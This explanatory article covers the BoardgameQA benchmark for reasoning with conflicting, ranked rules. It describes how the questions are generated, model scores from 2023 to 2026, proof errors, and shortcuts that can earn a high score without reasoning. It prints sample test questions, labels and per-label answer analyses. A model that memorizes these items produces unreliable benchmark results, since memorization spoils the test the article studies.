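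Keeping the animals separate also prevents circular proofs, in which a statement ends up supporting itself. Kazemi and colleagues also run a defeasible reasoning program on the finished theory to check that the intended statement follows. Keeping the branches apart makes the questions somewhat less realistic, because one fact can easily affect two disputes when several documents discuss the same people and events.

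Some versions also contain distractors, like the knife in the frog question. To create them, the program adds one or two extra conditions at each step and builds on those as well. A model then has to find the relevant chain among several irrelevant ones.

### Background knowledge that the question leaves out

With probability p_MissInfo, the program leaves out a fact that the model needs to apply a rule. For example, a question might include the fact that the dog is in Montreal and the rule that if the dog is in Canada, it unites with the cat. The model has to supply the missing fact that Montreal is in Canada.

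Kazemi and colleagues describe eleven kinds of background knowledge. Most fall into a few groups:

| Knowledge needed | Given fact | Condition of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Places | The dog is in Montreal. | The dog is in Canada. |
| Units of time | The dog is 13 and a half months old. | The dog is more than a year old. |
| Sums | The dog has two nice friends and five who are not. | The dog has fewer than ten friends. |
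| Spelling | The dog is named Paco and the cat Pashmak. | Their names start with the same letter. |
| Dates of events | The dog is watching a film from 2005. | The film came out after Covid-19 began. |
| Jobs and industries | The dog is a nurse. | The dog works in healthcare. |
| Uses of objects | The dog has a knife. | The dog has a sharp object. |
| Sizes | The dog has a ball with a radius of 15 inches. | The ball fits in a box of 28 × 35 × 35 inches. |

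The remaining kinds concern money, colors and pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, such as "The dog assassinated the mayor" and "The dog killed the mayor". The researchers wrote the lists for places, jobs and events by hand. The program generates the numerical cases. To create an age question, it picks an age in days and a second number to compare it with, then expresses each in days, weeks, months or years.

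In two rows of the table, the fact does not satisfy the condition. A film from 2005 came out before Covid-19. The ball's radius is smaller than every side of the box, but its diameter is 30 inches, so it is too wide for the 28-inch side. Mismatches like these are useful in a Type2 conflict, where the condition of the preferred rule must fail.

Kazemi and colleagues left knowledge out of the questions for two reasons. First, real problems seldom come with every relevant fact written down. Second, a language model can solve many logic tests with little reasoning by translating the text into logical formulas and having a conventional program, called a solver, work out what follows. If the question contains everything needed, a faithful translation is enough to get the right answer.

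A literal translation of the Montreal question is not enough for the solver. It contains one formula about Montreal and another about Canada, with nothing to connect the two names, so the solver cannot apply the rule and returns "unknown". The model could fix this by adding a formula for "Montreal is in Canada", but it would first have to detect the gap and recall the geography. Solvers can therefore still be used on questions with hidden knowledge, but the model has to add the missing facts to its translation.

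A drawback is that a wrong answer no longer has a single possible cause. A model might handle the conflict correctly but misjudge the size of a ball. BoardgameQA varies p_MissInfo to measure how much this matters, but the lowest value is 0.2, so even that version tests background knowledge along with conflict handling.

The program uses background knowledge only at the last step before the facts, when d = 1. At larger d, it would have to invent rules that lead to statements such as "the dog is named Paco", and Kazemi and colleagues considered such rules unnatural. In a question of depth 3, background knowledge therefore only connects the given facts to the first rules that use them, and the later steps rely only on stated rules.

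### Disproved and unknown questions

So far, the procedure produces only statements that follow from the theory. To get a disproved statement, the program builds a theory in the usual way and then negates the question. A question that Kazemi and colleagues print in full shows the result:

- Facts: The bee has $9. The shark has $48. The dragon leaves the liger's houses. The vampire is in Cape Town.
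- R1: If the vampire has more money than the shark and the bee combined, it disarms the bulldog.
- R2: If at least one animal leaves the liger's houses, the vampire does not disarm the bulldog.
- R3: If the vampire is in France, it disarms the bulldog.
- Preferences: R1 > R2 and R3 > R2.
- Question: Does the vampire disarm the bulldog?

R2 applies because the dragon leaves the liger's houses. Neither of the two rules that outrank it applies, since the question gives no amount for the vampire's money and Cape Town is not in France. The vampire therefore does not disarm the bulldog, which disproves the statement in the question. The proof would be just as long if the question were "Is it true that the vampire does not disarm the bulldog?", whose answer is "yes", so disproved questions require the same reasoning as proved ones.

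The pseudocode adds at most one conflicting rule at each step, but in this example two rules preferred over R2 conflict with it, and a model has to rule out both.

Unknown questions take more work. The program starts with a theory that proves the statement and alters it at random in one of four ways:

- It changes the action in a fact or rule.
- It makes a positive fact, or part of a rule, negative, or the reverse.
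- It replaces a fact with a new one.
- It reverses a preference.

After a change, a solver works out the new label. If the statement is still proved, or is now disproved, the program makes more changes until neither the statement nor its negation follows.

The frog theory shows why this check is necessary. Reversing the preference does not change the answer from "proved". Negating R1's conclusion changes the answer to "disproved", since the frog's savings now imply that it does not build the power plant. The answer becomes "unknown" only with a change such as cutting the frog's money to $50.

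Reversing a preference can still produce an unknown answer in a longer proof. If two rules that both apply conflict early in the proof, a later rule may need the winner's conclusion. After the reversal, the other rule wins, so the later rule's condition is no longer met and the proof can't reach an answer to the question. A model can recognize such a case only by resolving the early conflict correctly.

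### Training and test questions

Each version of BoardgameQA has 1,000 training questions, 500 validation questions and 1,000 test questions, divided equally among the three labels. Kazemi and colleagues used the validation questions to choose which training checkpoint of a model to test.

The training and test questions use the same six rule templates but different vocabulary. Each set has about 70 animals, and only the leopard appears in both. The training set has 22 actions, such as winking at another animal or burning its warehouse. The test set has 34 different actions, such as hugging an animal or tearing down its castle. The frog question mixes the two vocabularies because the dog, the lion and the cat are training animals, while the frog is a test animal.

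The researchers also wrote several English wordings for each kind of rule and used some of them only in the test. A training question might express template 6 as "If at least one animal…", while a test question asks whether such an animal exists and then gives the conclusion in a separate sentence. A fine-tuned model therefore has to recognize the same kinds of rule in wordings it was not trained on.

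Kazemi and colleagues included some categories of background knowledge only in the test set, to stop a model from learning the missing knowledge during fine-tuning. If the training questions repeatedly paired cities with their countries, for example, a model could learn those pairs without having known any geography beforehand. The paper does not list which categories appear only in the test set.

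## What models have scored, from 2023 to 2026

When BoardgameQA appeared in 2023, Google's own language models did badly on it, and one scored barely better than chance on questions that took only two steps. By September 2026, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that anyone can download, answered 92.8% of the questions correctly without special training for the test. Like the older models, it made more mistakes on longer proofs and on questions with many conflicts.

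### The 2023 experiments

Kazemi and colleagues tested three families of models (BERT, T5 and PaLM) and prepared them in different ways. In the names below, B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. FLAN-PaLM is PaLM with extra training in following instructions.

| Model | Preparation | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Fine-tuning | The label only |
| T5 1.1 XXL | Fine-tuning | A full proof, then the label |
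| PaLM 62B | Prompt-tuning | A full proof, then the label |
| PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B | Few-shot prompting | A chain of thought, then the label |
| FLAN-PaLM 540B | Few-shot prompting | A chain of thought, then the label |

Prompt-tuning lies between fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. A language model first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. In prompt-tuning, the researchers put extra lists (100 here) in front of the question and train only those lists, leaving the model itself unchanged. The trained lists work like a prompt, but a person couldn't read them.

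The few-shot models saw only three worked examples, one for each label, because BoardgameQA questions are long and more examples might not have fitted in the prompt. For each test question, the researchers drew the examples at random from the training set but made sure they included both a Type1 and a Type2 conflict.

The tuned models did reasonably well at depth 1, but their accuracy fell substantially at depths 2 and 3. The few-shot models did poorly at every depth. They included FLAN-PaLM, so instruction tuning had not taught that model to follow a preference between rules. PaLM 540B did better than PaLM 62B, which suggested that larger models might cope better. Kazemi and colleagues concluded that language models need tuning to learn to resolve conflicts by a stated preference.

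The BoardgameQA paper also contrasts its results with earlier work on consistent premises, where fine-tuned models came close to perfect scores even on long proofs. But contradictions are not the only difference that could have lowered the scores. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on tens of thousands of RuleTaker questions, whereas each version of BoardgameQA has 1,000 training questions. BoardgameQA also changes most of the vocabulary between training and test and leaves out facts that the model has to supply. Experiments that change one setting of the dataset generator at a time are better evidence about the effect of contradictions.

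### What made the questions harder in 2023

To reduce computation, Kazemi and colleagues ran these experiments with only four of the set-ups: BERT, T5, prompt-tuned PaLM 62B and few-shot PaLM 540B. All the questions had a depth of 2.

The first experiment varied the chance of a conflict at each step, using 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Every model's accuracy fell with each increase. BERT did better than chance at 0 and 0.2 but was close to chance at 0.5 and 0.8. Since the depth was the same throughout, longer chains of rules cannot explain the decline.

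Some of the decline may still come from the size of the questions, because each conflict adds at least one rule, which makes the question longer and gives it more branches to check. To separate the effect of size from that of the conflicts themselves, a tester would have to pad the questions without conflicts to the same length, for example with distractors.

The type of conflict mattered less. Kazemi and colleagues compared a set with mostly Type1 conflicts, a balanced set and a set with mostly Type2 conflicts. Models did slightly better on the set described as mostly Type1, but the parameter values given for the two unbalanced sets contradict their descriptions. If the values are right, Type2 conflicts were easier.

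The descriptions better match what each type of conflict requires. Only a Type2 conflict requires a model to establish that some condition of the preferred rule cannot be proved, so the model has to check everything in the theory that might prove that condition.

The tuned models did better on both lopsided sets than on the balanced one. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that a model trained on mostly one type of conflict has less to learn. If so, part of a tuned model's score reflects how well its training set matched the test, and real documents may not match the training set as well.

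As the share of rules that required background knowledge missing from the problem rose from 20% to 50% and 80%, the fine-tuned models (BERT and T5) lost accuracy, while the two PaLM set-ups barely changed. PaLM is much larger and had presumably learned more facts about cities, jobs and dates. Kazemi and colleagues add that rules about real things may also be easier for such a model than made-up rules about animals, which would offset the extra work of supplying the missing knowledge.

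Each step included zero, one or two distractors. One per step did the tuned models little harm, perhaps because irrelevant material makes it harder for a model to pick up accidental patterns during training, but two per step caused a substantial drop. The few-shot model's score fell steadily but only slightly. This small decline isn't necessarily a sign of robustness, because the score was already low and had little room to fall.

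### A deeper version in 2025

BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a 2025 collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, designed to replace an older collection on which the best models had scored close to full marks. One task is a version of BoardgameQA with depths of 6 to 8 instead of 1 to 3.

The added depth increases the work more than proportionally because proofs branch. Above the last step, BoardgameQA's generator chooses from five rule templates, two of which have two conditions. If it picks them equally often, each rule has 1.4 conditions on average, and each condition needs its own rule at the next level down. Even without conflicts, an average proof then uses about 4 rules at depth 3, 16 at depth 6 and 34 at depth 8.

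The task has only 200 questions, so luck affects the scores more than on the original test. For a model with true accuracy *p* on *n* questions, about 95% of results fall within this distance of *p*:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, that is about seven points in either direction.

| Model | Correct answers out of 200 | Accuracy | Margin applied |
|---|---|---|---|
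| DeepSeek R1 | 151 | 75.5% | 69.5–81.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | 106 | 53.0% | 46.1–59.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85 | 42.5% | 35.6–49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 41.0% | 34.2–47.8% |
| Guessing | about 67 | 33.3% | 26.8–39.9% |

DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini are reasoning models, and "high" means that o3-mini ran at its highest reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o are ordinary language models. Their scores differ by three questions, which is too few to rank one above the other. GPT-4o's score is just outside the range that guessing would usually produce.

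DeepSeek R1 answered 45 more questions correctly than o3-mini, far too large a gap to be due to chance. Long intermediate reasoning seems to help, but two reasoning models could still differ greatly in how well they used it.

### Two opposite errors over "unknown"

A model can show that a statement is proved by finding one line of reasoning that survives every conflict, but to show that it is unknown, the model has to rule out every line of reasoning for or against it. The number of lines to check grows quickly with depth.

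In 2023, models that had learned to write out proofs almost stopped using the label "unknown" when the questions became longer. Each test set had about 333 unknown questions. Prompt-tuned PaLM 62B labeled 268 of them correctly at depth 1 (about 80%) but only 2 at depth 2. Even if it had answered every other question at depth 2 correctly, its overall accuracy there could have been at most about 67%.

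Kazemi and colleagues suggest that when there were too many possible proofs to explore, the models began one without first checking that it would reach a conclusion. Some of these proofs reached one by changing the facts or rules in the question.

The models given the deeper test in 2025 made the opposite error and answered "unknown" too often. This also looks like a failure of search. "Unknown" is the correct label when no proof exists, but a model may also give that answer when it has searched and failed to find a proof that does exist. Ruling out a proof requires a complete search, which is long at depth 8.

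The question about the leopard and the peace flag illustrates both errors. The leopard raises the flag if the whale rolls the dice for it and the buffalo does not attack the leopard's fields. A separate rule establishes each condition, so the statement is proved. A model that derives the first condition but misses the rule about the buffalo will find the second unsupported and answer "unknown", which is the error of 2025. If a tester deletes the fact about the buffalo, the second condition is unsupported and the correct label becomes "unknown". A model that still writes a proof, treating the first condition as sufficient, makes the error of 2023.

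The earlier error is usually worse for someone relying on the answers, because the model gives a definite conclusion that the sources do not support and a written argument for it. A needless "unknown" at least prompts the user to look again, although a system that abstains on most hard questions is not much use.

The label does not account for all the difficulty models had in 2023. Kazemi and colleagues suspected it might hurt the few-shot models in particular, because it is hard to write a natural worked example of failing to find a proof. They built a version with only proved and disproved questions, and the models showed much the same pattern, apart from some improvement by T5 at depth 2.

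### Scores in 2026

Deveci and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on all 15 versions of the original test, 15,000 questions in total. The scores here are from before they trained the model further in an experiment. The model could write up to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, and longer answers counted as wrong.

| What varied | Settings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
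| Depth | 1, 2, 3 | 96.0%, 93.5%, 88.9% |
| Chance of a conflict at each step | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 96.9%, 95.7%, 93.5%, 91.5% |
| Type of conflict | Mostly Type1, balanced, mostly Type2 | 94.1%, 93.5%, 91.2% |
| Chance that a rule needs background knowledge | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 92.5%, 93.5%, 92.3% |
| Distractors per step | 0, 1, 2 | 93.5%, 93.3%, 90.2% |

93.5% appears in every row because it is the figure for the default set at depth 2, and each of the other sets differs from that one in a single setting. Deveci and colleagues label the two lopsided sets of conflicts only "easy" and "difficult". In the table, "easy" is assumed to mean mostly Type1, which fits the 2023 descriptions. Each figure is based on 1,000 questions and has a margin of error of one to two points.

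Conflicts still cause errors. The share of wrong answers rises from 3.1% without conflicts to 6.5% at the default rate and 8.5% at the highest rate. Removing conflicts from the default settings eliminates about half of the model's errors, though it also shortens the questions.

The effect of depth is harder to interpret because deeper questions contain more conflicts. The error rate rises from 4.0% at depth 1 to 11.1% at depth 3. But the model scored 96.9% on two-step questions without conflicts, no worse than the 96.0% it scored on one-step questions, about half of which contained a conflict. This suggests that a second step by itself reduces accuracy very little. There is no comparable set without conflicts at depth 3.

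Qwen3.5-4B's score on the balanced set of conflicts now falls between its scores on the two lopsided sets. It had no training for any of the three, so this supports the suggestion that the 2023 models did worst on the balanced set because of how they had learned. Background knowledge makes no clear difference, as with the much larger PaLM in 2023. Two distractors per step lower the score but one does not, as with the old tuned models.

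The "unknown" label no longer seems to be much of an obstacle either. On the two-label version, which omits it, Qwen3.5-4B scored 94.1%, 91.5% and 90.2% at depths 1, 2 and 3. The first two scores are lower than on the three-label version, even though guessing would give 50% instead of 33%. The versions are not quite comparable, because every question in the two-label version has a conflict at the final step. Still, if unknown questions had been a major source of errors, removing them should have raised the scores.

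On the deeper version from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Qwen3.5-4B answered 171 of the 200 questions correctly, or 85.5% (80.6% to 90.4% allowing for sampling error). This 4-billion-parameter model scored ten points higher than DeepSeek R1 had the year before. Testers may have used different prompts and length limits, but those differences are unlikely to explain the gap between Qwen3.5-4B's score and GPT-4o's 41.0%.

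The result is also higher than the scores at depths 1 to 3 would suggest. Accuracy fell by about 3.5 points for each extra step in that range, and if that trend had continued in a straight line, it would have reached about 75% at depth 7. But the score at depths 6 to 8 was close enough to the 88.9% at depth 3 that the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps errors do not build up evenly as proofs grow. The deeper version may also be easier in other ways, such as the number of conflicts per step, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

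### Differences between models

In a separate comparison, Deveci and colleagues gave 12 configurations of recent models the same 1,500 questions, 100 from each version of the original test. All the models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Gemma comes from Google and GPT-OSS from OpenAI. A suffix such as A4B means the model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time. "High" and "xhigh" are levels of reasoning effort, and "thinking" is the long intermediate reasoning that users can switch on or off in some models.

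| Model | Accuracy on BoardgameQA |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (high) | 96.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (high) | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (xhigh) | 93.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (thinking off) | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 90.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 73.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 73.2% |

Eight of the 12 models scored at least 90%. The other four were all Gemma models, and the smallest of these scored higher than two of the larger ones. Size made no visible difference among the Qwen3.5 models either. A model's family, and presumably how its developers trained it, predicts its score better than its number of parameters.

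With thinking switched off, Qwen3.5-27B answered about five fewer of the 1,500 questions correctly. Most of these questions therefore do not require long reasoning, at least for a model of that size. Even with thinking off, a model can still work through some steps in its visible answer before it reaches the label.

None of the 12 models is among the strongest of 2026. The best proprietary systems would probably score at least as high as GPT-OSS-120B, so the original test has little room to measure further progress.

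### What near-perfect scores at depths 1 to 3 mean

In 2023, Kazemi and colleagues found that models needed tuning before they could resolve conflicts by a stated preference. Small downloadable models now do this without any tuning for the task. A good current model will usually give the correct label when the facts, rules and preferences are written out and the answer takes one to three steps.

Memorization could explain some of this improvement, but not all of it. BoardgameQA's questions and answers have been public since 2023, and developers may have trained models on them, knowingly or not. Deveci and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to generate new questions. But a model that had only memorized the answers should do equally well on every version, and Qwen3.5-4B made more errors as the conflicts, steps and distractors increased.

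An accuracy of 88.9% at depth 3 means that one answer in nine is wrong. If errors are independent, someone who asks ten such questions has about a 69% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. That may be acceptable for a person checking library hours, but probably not for someone deciding claims under an insurance policy with many exceptions.

The scores also measure only whether the label is correct. With three labels to choose from, some faulty proofs will reach the correct one by luck.

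A high score on one test also does not carry over to every other way of weighing conflicting arguments. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-27B are within a point of each other on BoardgameQA, but on ArgGYM, the newer test that applies both last-link and weakest-link, the 4B model completed 22.4% of the tasks and the 27B model 39.3%. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B are less than two points apart on ArgGYM but almost 12 points apart on BoardgameQA. Across the 12 set-ups, the two tests rank the models in only loosely similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation).

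Part of the reason is that BoardgameQA requires much less. A model only has to choose one of three labels, while many ArgGYM tasks require a complete list of judgments and count as failed if any is wrong. BoardgameQA also has no ties, always states the relevant preference, and keeps the branches of a proof separate. A score of 95% therefore shows only that a model can handle conflicts with these simplifications.

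## Telling rule application from shortcuts

A model can score well above chance without applying the rules if it finds a shortcut, meaning a surface regularity in the questions that predicts the correct labels. A model that scores 95% by applying the rules should do about as well on other ranked sources of similar complexity, but one that relies on a quirk of the question generator may fail on questions from elsewhere.

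### A near-perfect score without the logic

The best-known demonstration, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), uses consistent premises. The researchers trained BERT on puzzles about a person called Alice. Each puzzle lists adjectives that are true of her and rules such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and the model has to decide whether another adjective follows. The wording never varies and the puzzles need no background knowledge. The researchers also showed that BERT is large enough for the task by setting its parameters by hand to produce a version that solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

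They then generated training puzzles in two ways. One method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The other first sets which adjectives should follow, then picks facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any puzzle of this kind, so a model that had learned the logic should do equally well on both. The scores below are for puzzles that take six steps and have two possible answers.

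| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts first | Facts first | 95.5% |
| Facts first | Answers first | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Facts first | 69.2% |
| Both kinds | Both kinds | 95.6% |
| Both kinds | Answers first, slightly altered | 55.2% |

BERT had learned statistics that correlate with the answer, and the simplest was the number of rules. In the facts-first puzzles, the adjective was provable about half the time when there were 38 rules and 92.7% of the time when there were 80. The share rises because the logic is monotonic, meaning that an extra rule never removes a conclusion and sometimes adds one.

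When Zhang and colleagues balanced the training puzzles so that the number of rules no longer gave the answer away, accuracy on the six-step answers-first puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But they could not remove every such clue. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". This rose to 97.5% among those whose average rule length also fell in a narrow range, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. They would have had to generate at least 5.5, 20 and 56 times as many puzzles as they kept to balance the answers in these three groups.

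The argument from monotonicity does not apply to defeasible theories, where an extra rule can remove a conclusion. BoardgameQA could still have its own regularities, and the models tuned in 2023 could have learned them from the 1,000 training questions. Models tested without that tuning, such as Qwen3.5-4B in 2026, could have learned them only if their general training data included the public questions. They may still use broader shortcuts, such as always following the higher-ranked rule.

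### Marking the proof as well as the label

Kazemi and colleagues cite the BERT result as one reason to examine proofs. They did so at depth 2 for T5, prompt-tuned PaLM 62B and few-shot PaLM 540B, using only questions that the model had labeled correctly. They also left out unknown questions, which have no proof to compare. They used three measures:

- Rule F1 compares the rules that the model used to derive new conclusions with the rules in the reference proof.
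- Conflict F1 compares the pairs of rules between which the two proofs settle a conflict.
- Overall proof accuracy is the share of proofs that the researchers judged correct when they read 50 from each model.

F1 is a standard measure of overlap. With G for the set in the reference proof and M for the set in the model's proof:

F1 = 2 × |G ∩ M| / (|G| + |M|)

F1 is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the question about the leopard and the peace flag, the reference proof uses R1, R2 and R4 and resolves one conflict, between R3 and R4. Suppose a model uses R2 to show that the whale rolls the dice, then applies R4 without establishing the condition about the buffalo, and correctly sets R3 aside. Its Rule F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8 and its Conflict F1 is 1. It also gives the right label, but its proof is wrong because R4 requires both conditions.

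A wrong proof can even get full marks on both F1 measures. For example, a model might use all three rules but set R3 aside by inventing the fact that the leopard respects the kudu. It has still named the right rules and the right pair, so only someone who reads the proof will notice the invented fact.

All three models chose the rules fairly well. Few-shot PaLM 540B handled conflicts poorly, and the two tuned models did much better. All three often wrote wrong proofs for questions they had labeled correctly, though prompt-tuned PaLM 62B did so less often than T5 and PaLM 540B. With 50 proofs per model, sampling error can shift a percentage near 50% by about 14 points in either direction, so only large differences between the models are meaningful.

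Incorrect proofs end in the correct label so often partly because there are few labels to choose from. At depth 2, prompt-tuned PaLM 62B almost never answered "unknown", which left two labels, so a proof with an error could still end in the correct one about half the time.

### Six ways a proof goes wrong

Kazemi and colleagues list six common errors and print examples of them:

| Error | Example |
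|---|---|
| Inventing or misreading a conflict or preference | The question ranks Rule 3 above Rule 1, and the model writes that Rule 1 is preferred. |
| Getting the missing knowledge wrong | The model puts a ball with a radius of 29 inches into a box whose longest side is 26.3 inches. |
| Misunderstanding a rule | A seahorse surrenders to the swan if its basketball fits in a certain box. The model finds another reason for the surrender and concludes that the ball fits. |
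| Proving only one of two conditions | The model applies a rule about a cougar and a pelican after checking only the cougar. |
| Following a distractor | The model works out correctly that a woodpecker's ball fits in a box, which has no bearing on the question. |
| Changing the facts or rules | A rule applies to otters more than four years old. The model changes "more" to "less" so that it covers an otter of 15 months. |

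The cougar question is worth taking apart because the label was right. It asks whether the badger falls on a square of the mouse (a move in the imaginary game). The relevant rules are:

- R1: If an animal smiles at the beetle and convinces the ostrich, it negotiates a deal with the badger.
- R4: If an animal brings an oil tank for the shark, it does not shout at the badger.
- R5: If the cougar negotiates a deal with the badger and the pelican shouts at the badger, the badger falls on a square of the mouse.
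- Preference: R4 > R3, where R3 is a further rule.

PaLM 540B correctly answered "proved" on one question despite errors in its reasoning. In that question, the cougar smiles at the beetle and convinces the ostrich. The model correctly used R1 to conclude that the cougar negotiates a deal, but then applied R5 without showing that the pelican shouts. It also claimed that R5 is preferred over the conflicting rule R4. The question states no such preference, and the two rules do not conflict, since one is about shouting and the other is about falling on a square.

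Adding one fact to the question would expose the mistake. If the facts also stated that the pelican brings an oil tank for the shark, R4 would apply and override R3, so the pelican would not shout and R5 would lose one of its conditions. The correct label would become "unknown", but the model's written argument would still end in "proved" because no part of it depends on the pelican.

### What two crude habits would score

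BoardgameQA's generator adds conflicts with known probabilities, so evaluators can calculate how well a model could score by using a shortcut instead of the full definition. One shortcut is to follow the preferred rule in every conflict without checking whether its condition holds. Another is to ignore preferences and apply every rule whose condition holds.

| Situation | Follow the preferred rule | Ignore preferences |
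|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Right | Right |
| Type1, losing rule's condition not met | Right | Right |
| Type1, both conditions met | Right | Two opposite conclusions, so a guess |
| Type2 | Wrong | Right |

At the default settings, half of the rules in a proof involve a conflict, and half of those conflicts are Type2. Always following the preferred rule therefore gives the wrong result at a quarter of the steps. A chain of three rules is correct only if every step is, which happens 0.75³ ≈ 42% of the time. Most proofs branch and need more than three rules. With six rules, every step is correct 0.75⁶ ≈ 18% of the time.

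A simpler version of the shortcut does better. It skips the chain and uses only the rules whose conclusions would answer the question. If these rules agree, it takes their conclusion, and if they conflict, it takes the preferred rule's conclusion. On proved and disproved questions this is right 75% of the time at any depth, because the result depends only on the last step. It never answers "unknown", so its score on the three-label test would be two thirds of 75%, or 50%, against 33% for guessing.

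This may help explain why tuned models in a 2023 study did better on both lopsided sets of conflicts than on the balanced one. If 80% of conflicts are Type1, a model that always takes the preferred rule goes wrong at the last step only 10% of the time and scores 60% overall. If 80% are Type2, always taking the less preferred rule also scores 60%. In each case, a model that has learned the right habit scores ten points higher than it would on the balanced set. Kazemi and colleagues suggested that models tuned on lopsided sets had less to learn, and those models may have learned habits like these.

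A model that ignores preferences is harder to detect. The preference decides the answer only in a Type1 conflict where both conditions are met, and the published settings don't specify how often this happens. If it happens in half of Type1 conflicts, the preference matters at one step in eight, and about two thirds of three-rule chains (0.875³ ≈ 67%) contain no such step. The model still has to check every condition, so it is doing real deduction, but it could score well on a test of ranked contradictory information without ever using the ranking.

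These figures are derivations from the pseudocode, and the only baseline in the BoardgameQA paper is the 33% from always giving the same label. The released questions offer a check. *BoardgameQA Hard*, a copy of the questions and proofs on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, begins with training questions from the one-step version that has only proved and disproved labels. The first 33 break down as follows:

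| Situation | Questions | Follow the preferred rule | Ignore preferences | Follow the less preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 9 | 9 right | 9 right | 9 right |
| Type1 | 3 | 3 right | 0 or 1 right, the rest guesses | 0 right |
| Type2 | 21 | 0 right | 21 right | 21 right |
| Total | 33 | 12 right | 30 or 31 right | 30 right |

The uncertain case involves a starfish with a green card and a rule about primary colors. Green is a primary color for light but not for paint. If green counts as primary, both rules apply and the answer depends on which one is preferred. The preference therefore determines two or three of the 33 answers.

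The last column is more worrying. Someone who always chooses the less preferred rule, or the only available conclusion when there is no conflict, gets 30 of the 33 questions right (91%) without reading any facts. This works because 21 of the 24 conflicts are Type2. If both types were equally likely, three or fewer Type1 conflicts would occur in about one in 7,000 samples of this size, so this version probably used different settings or a program that differs from the published pseudocode. The sample is small and comes from the easiest version, and the default three-label sets may have a different mix. Still, fine-tuning a model on questions like these would strongly reward this shortcut.

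### A warning about the two-label version

Kazemi and colleagues warn of a related problem. Unless the generator's first step always adds a conflict, the two-label version has a spurious correlation that a model could exploit "without doing any reasoning". The generator works backward, so its first step is the last step of the proof.

The paper does not describe the correlation, but the way the generator works produces one between a rule's wording and the answer. In one question from the released sample, the jellyfish has a white card, and the only rule is that if it has a card in one of the colors of the Italian flag, it does not prepare armor for the hippopotamus. The question is whether it prepares the armor. A model can answer "disproved" without checking whether white is in the Italian flag, because the only rule about the armor contains "not" and "unknown" is not an option. Adding a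 conflicting rule removes this clue because the theory then contains a rule for each answer.

According to the paper, this is why the researchers set the chance of a conflict at that step to 100%. The nine released questions without a conflict do not fit that description, and the clue gives the right answer to all nine. The clue is weaker in the three-label version because it can separate "proved" from "disproved" but cannot rule out "unknown".

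### Right answers from failed searches

A model that answers "unknown" whenever it gives up its search will get most "unknown" questions right for the wrong reason. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) counted how often models gave this answer on the deeper version of BoardgameQA, where "unknown" is the correct label for only a third of the questions.

These counts and the scores together show the minimum number of correct answers that were "unknown". GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 82.4% of the 200 questions, so it gave at most 35 other answers. It got 82 questions right, so at least 47 of its correct answers were "unknown".

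| Model | Share of answers that were "unknown" | Correct answers | Correct answers that were "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4% | 82 | At least 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.3% | 85 | At least 32 |
| o3-mini (high) | 65.5% | 106 | At least 37 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.7% | 151 | At least 31 |

About 133 of the questions have a proof for or against the statement. GPT-4o got at most 35 of these right (26%), although its overall score was 41.0%. Guessing randomly between "proved" and "disproved" would get about half of them right. DeepSeek R1 got at least 84 right (63%), so its lead over GPT-4o on these questions is much larger than the gap between their overall scores. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would make this difference visible.

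### Groups of questions that differ in one detail

A better way to detect crude habits is to ask nearly identical questions and require a model to get all of them right. The frog question can illustrate this. R1 leads to "the frog builds the power plant" and its condition is met. R2 leads to the opposite conclusion, but only if the frog attacks the cat's fields. A tester can reverse the preference, add the attack as a fact, or do both:

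| Preference | Attack among the facts? | Correct answer | Follow the preferred rule | Ignore preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 > R2 | No | Builds | Builds | Builds |
| R1 > R2 | Yes | Builds | Builds | Guess |
| R2 > R1 | No | Builds | Does not build | Builds |
| R2 > R1 | Yes | Does not build | Does not build | Guess |

The two versions with the attack differ only in the direction of the preference, so a model that ignores preferences has no basis for treating them differently. But a model that always follows the preferred rule gets both right, so this pair doesn't detect that shortcut. The two versions with R2 > R1 do, because they differ only in whether R2's condition is met.

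Scoring the four questions as a group makes better use of this design than scoring each one separately. A model that always follows the preferred rule gets three of the four right, as does one that always answers "builds", but neither gets any credit if all four answers must be right. A model that guesses in the two uncertain cases still has a one-in-four chance of getting credit for one group, and a one-in-16 chance of getting credit for both of two groups.

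BoardgameQA's generator does not produce groups like this, although it sometimes reverses a preference to make a question unknown.

### New names, new order and new questions

Other changes do not affect the correct answer, so if they change a model's answers, that is a sign that something other than the rules is influencing the model.

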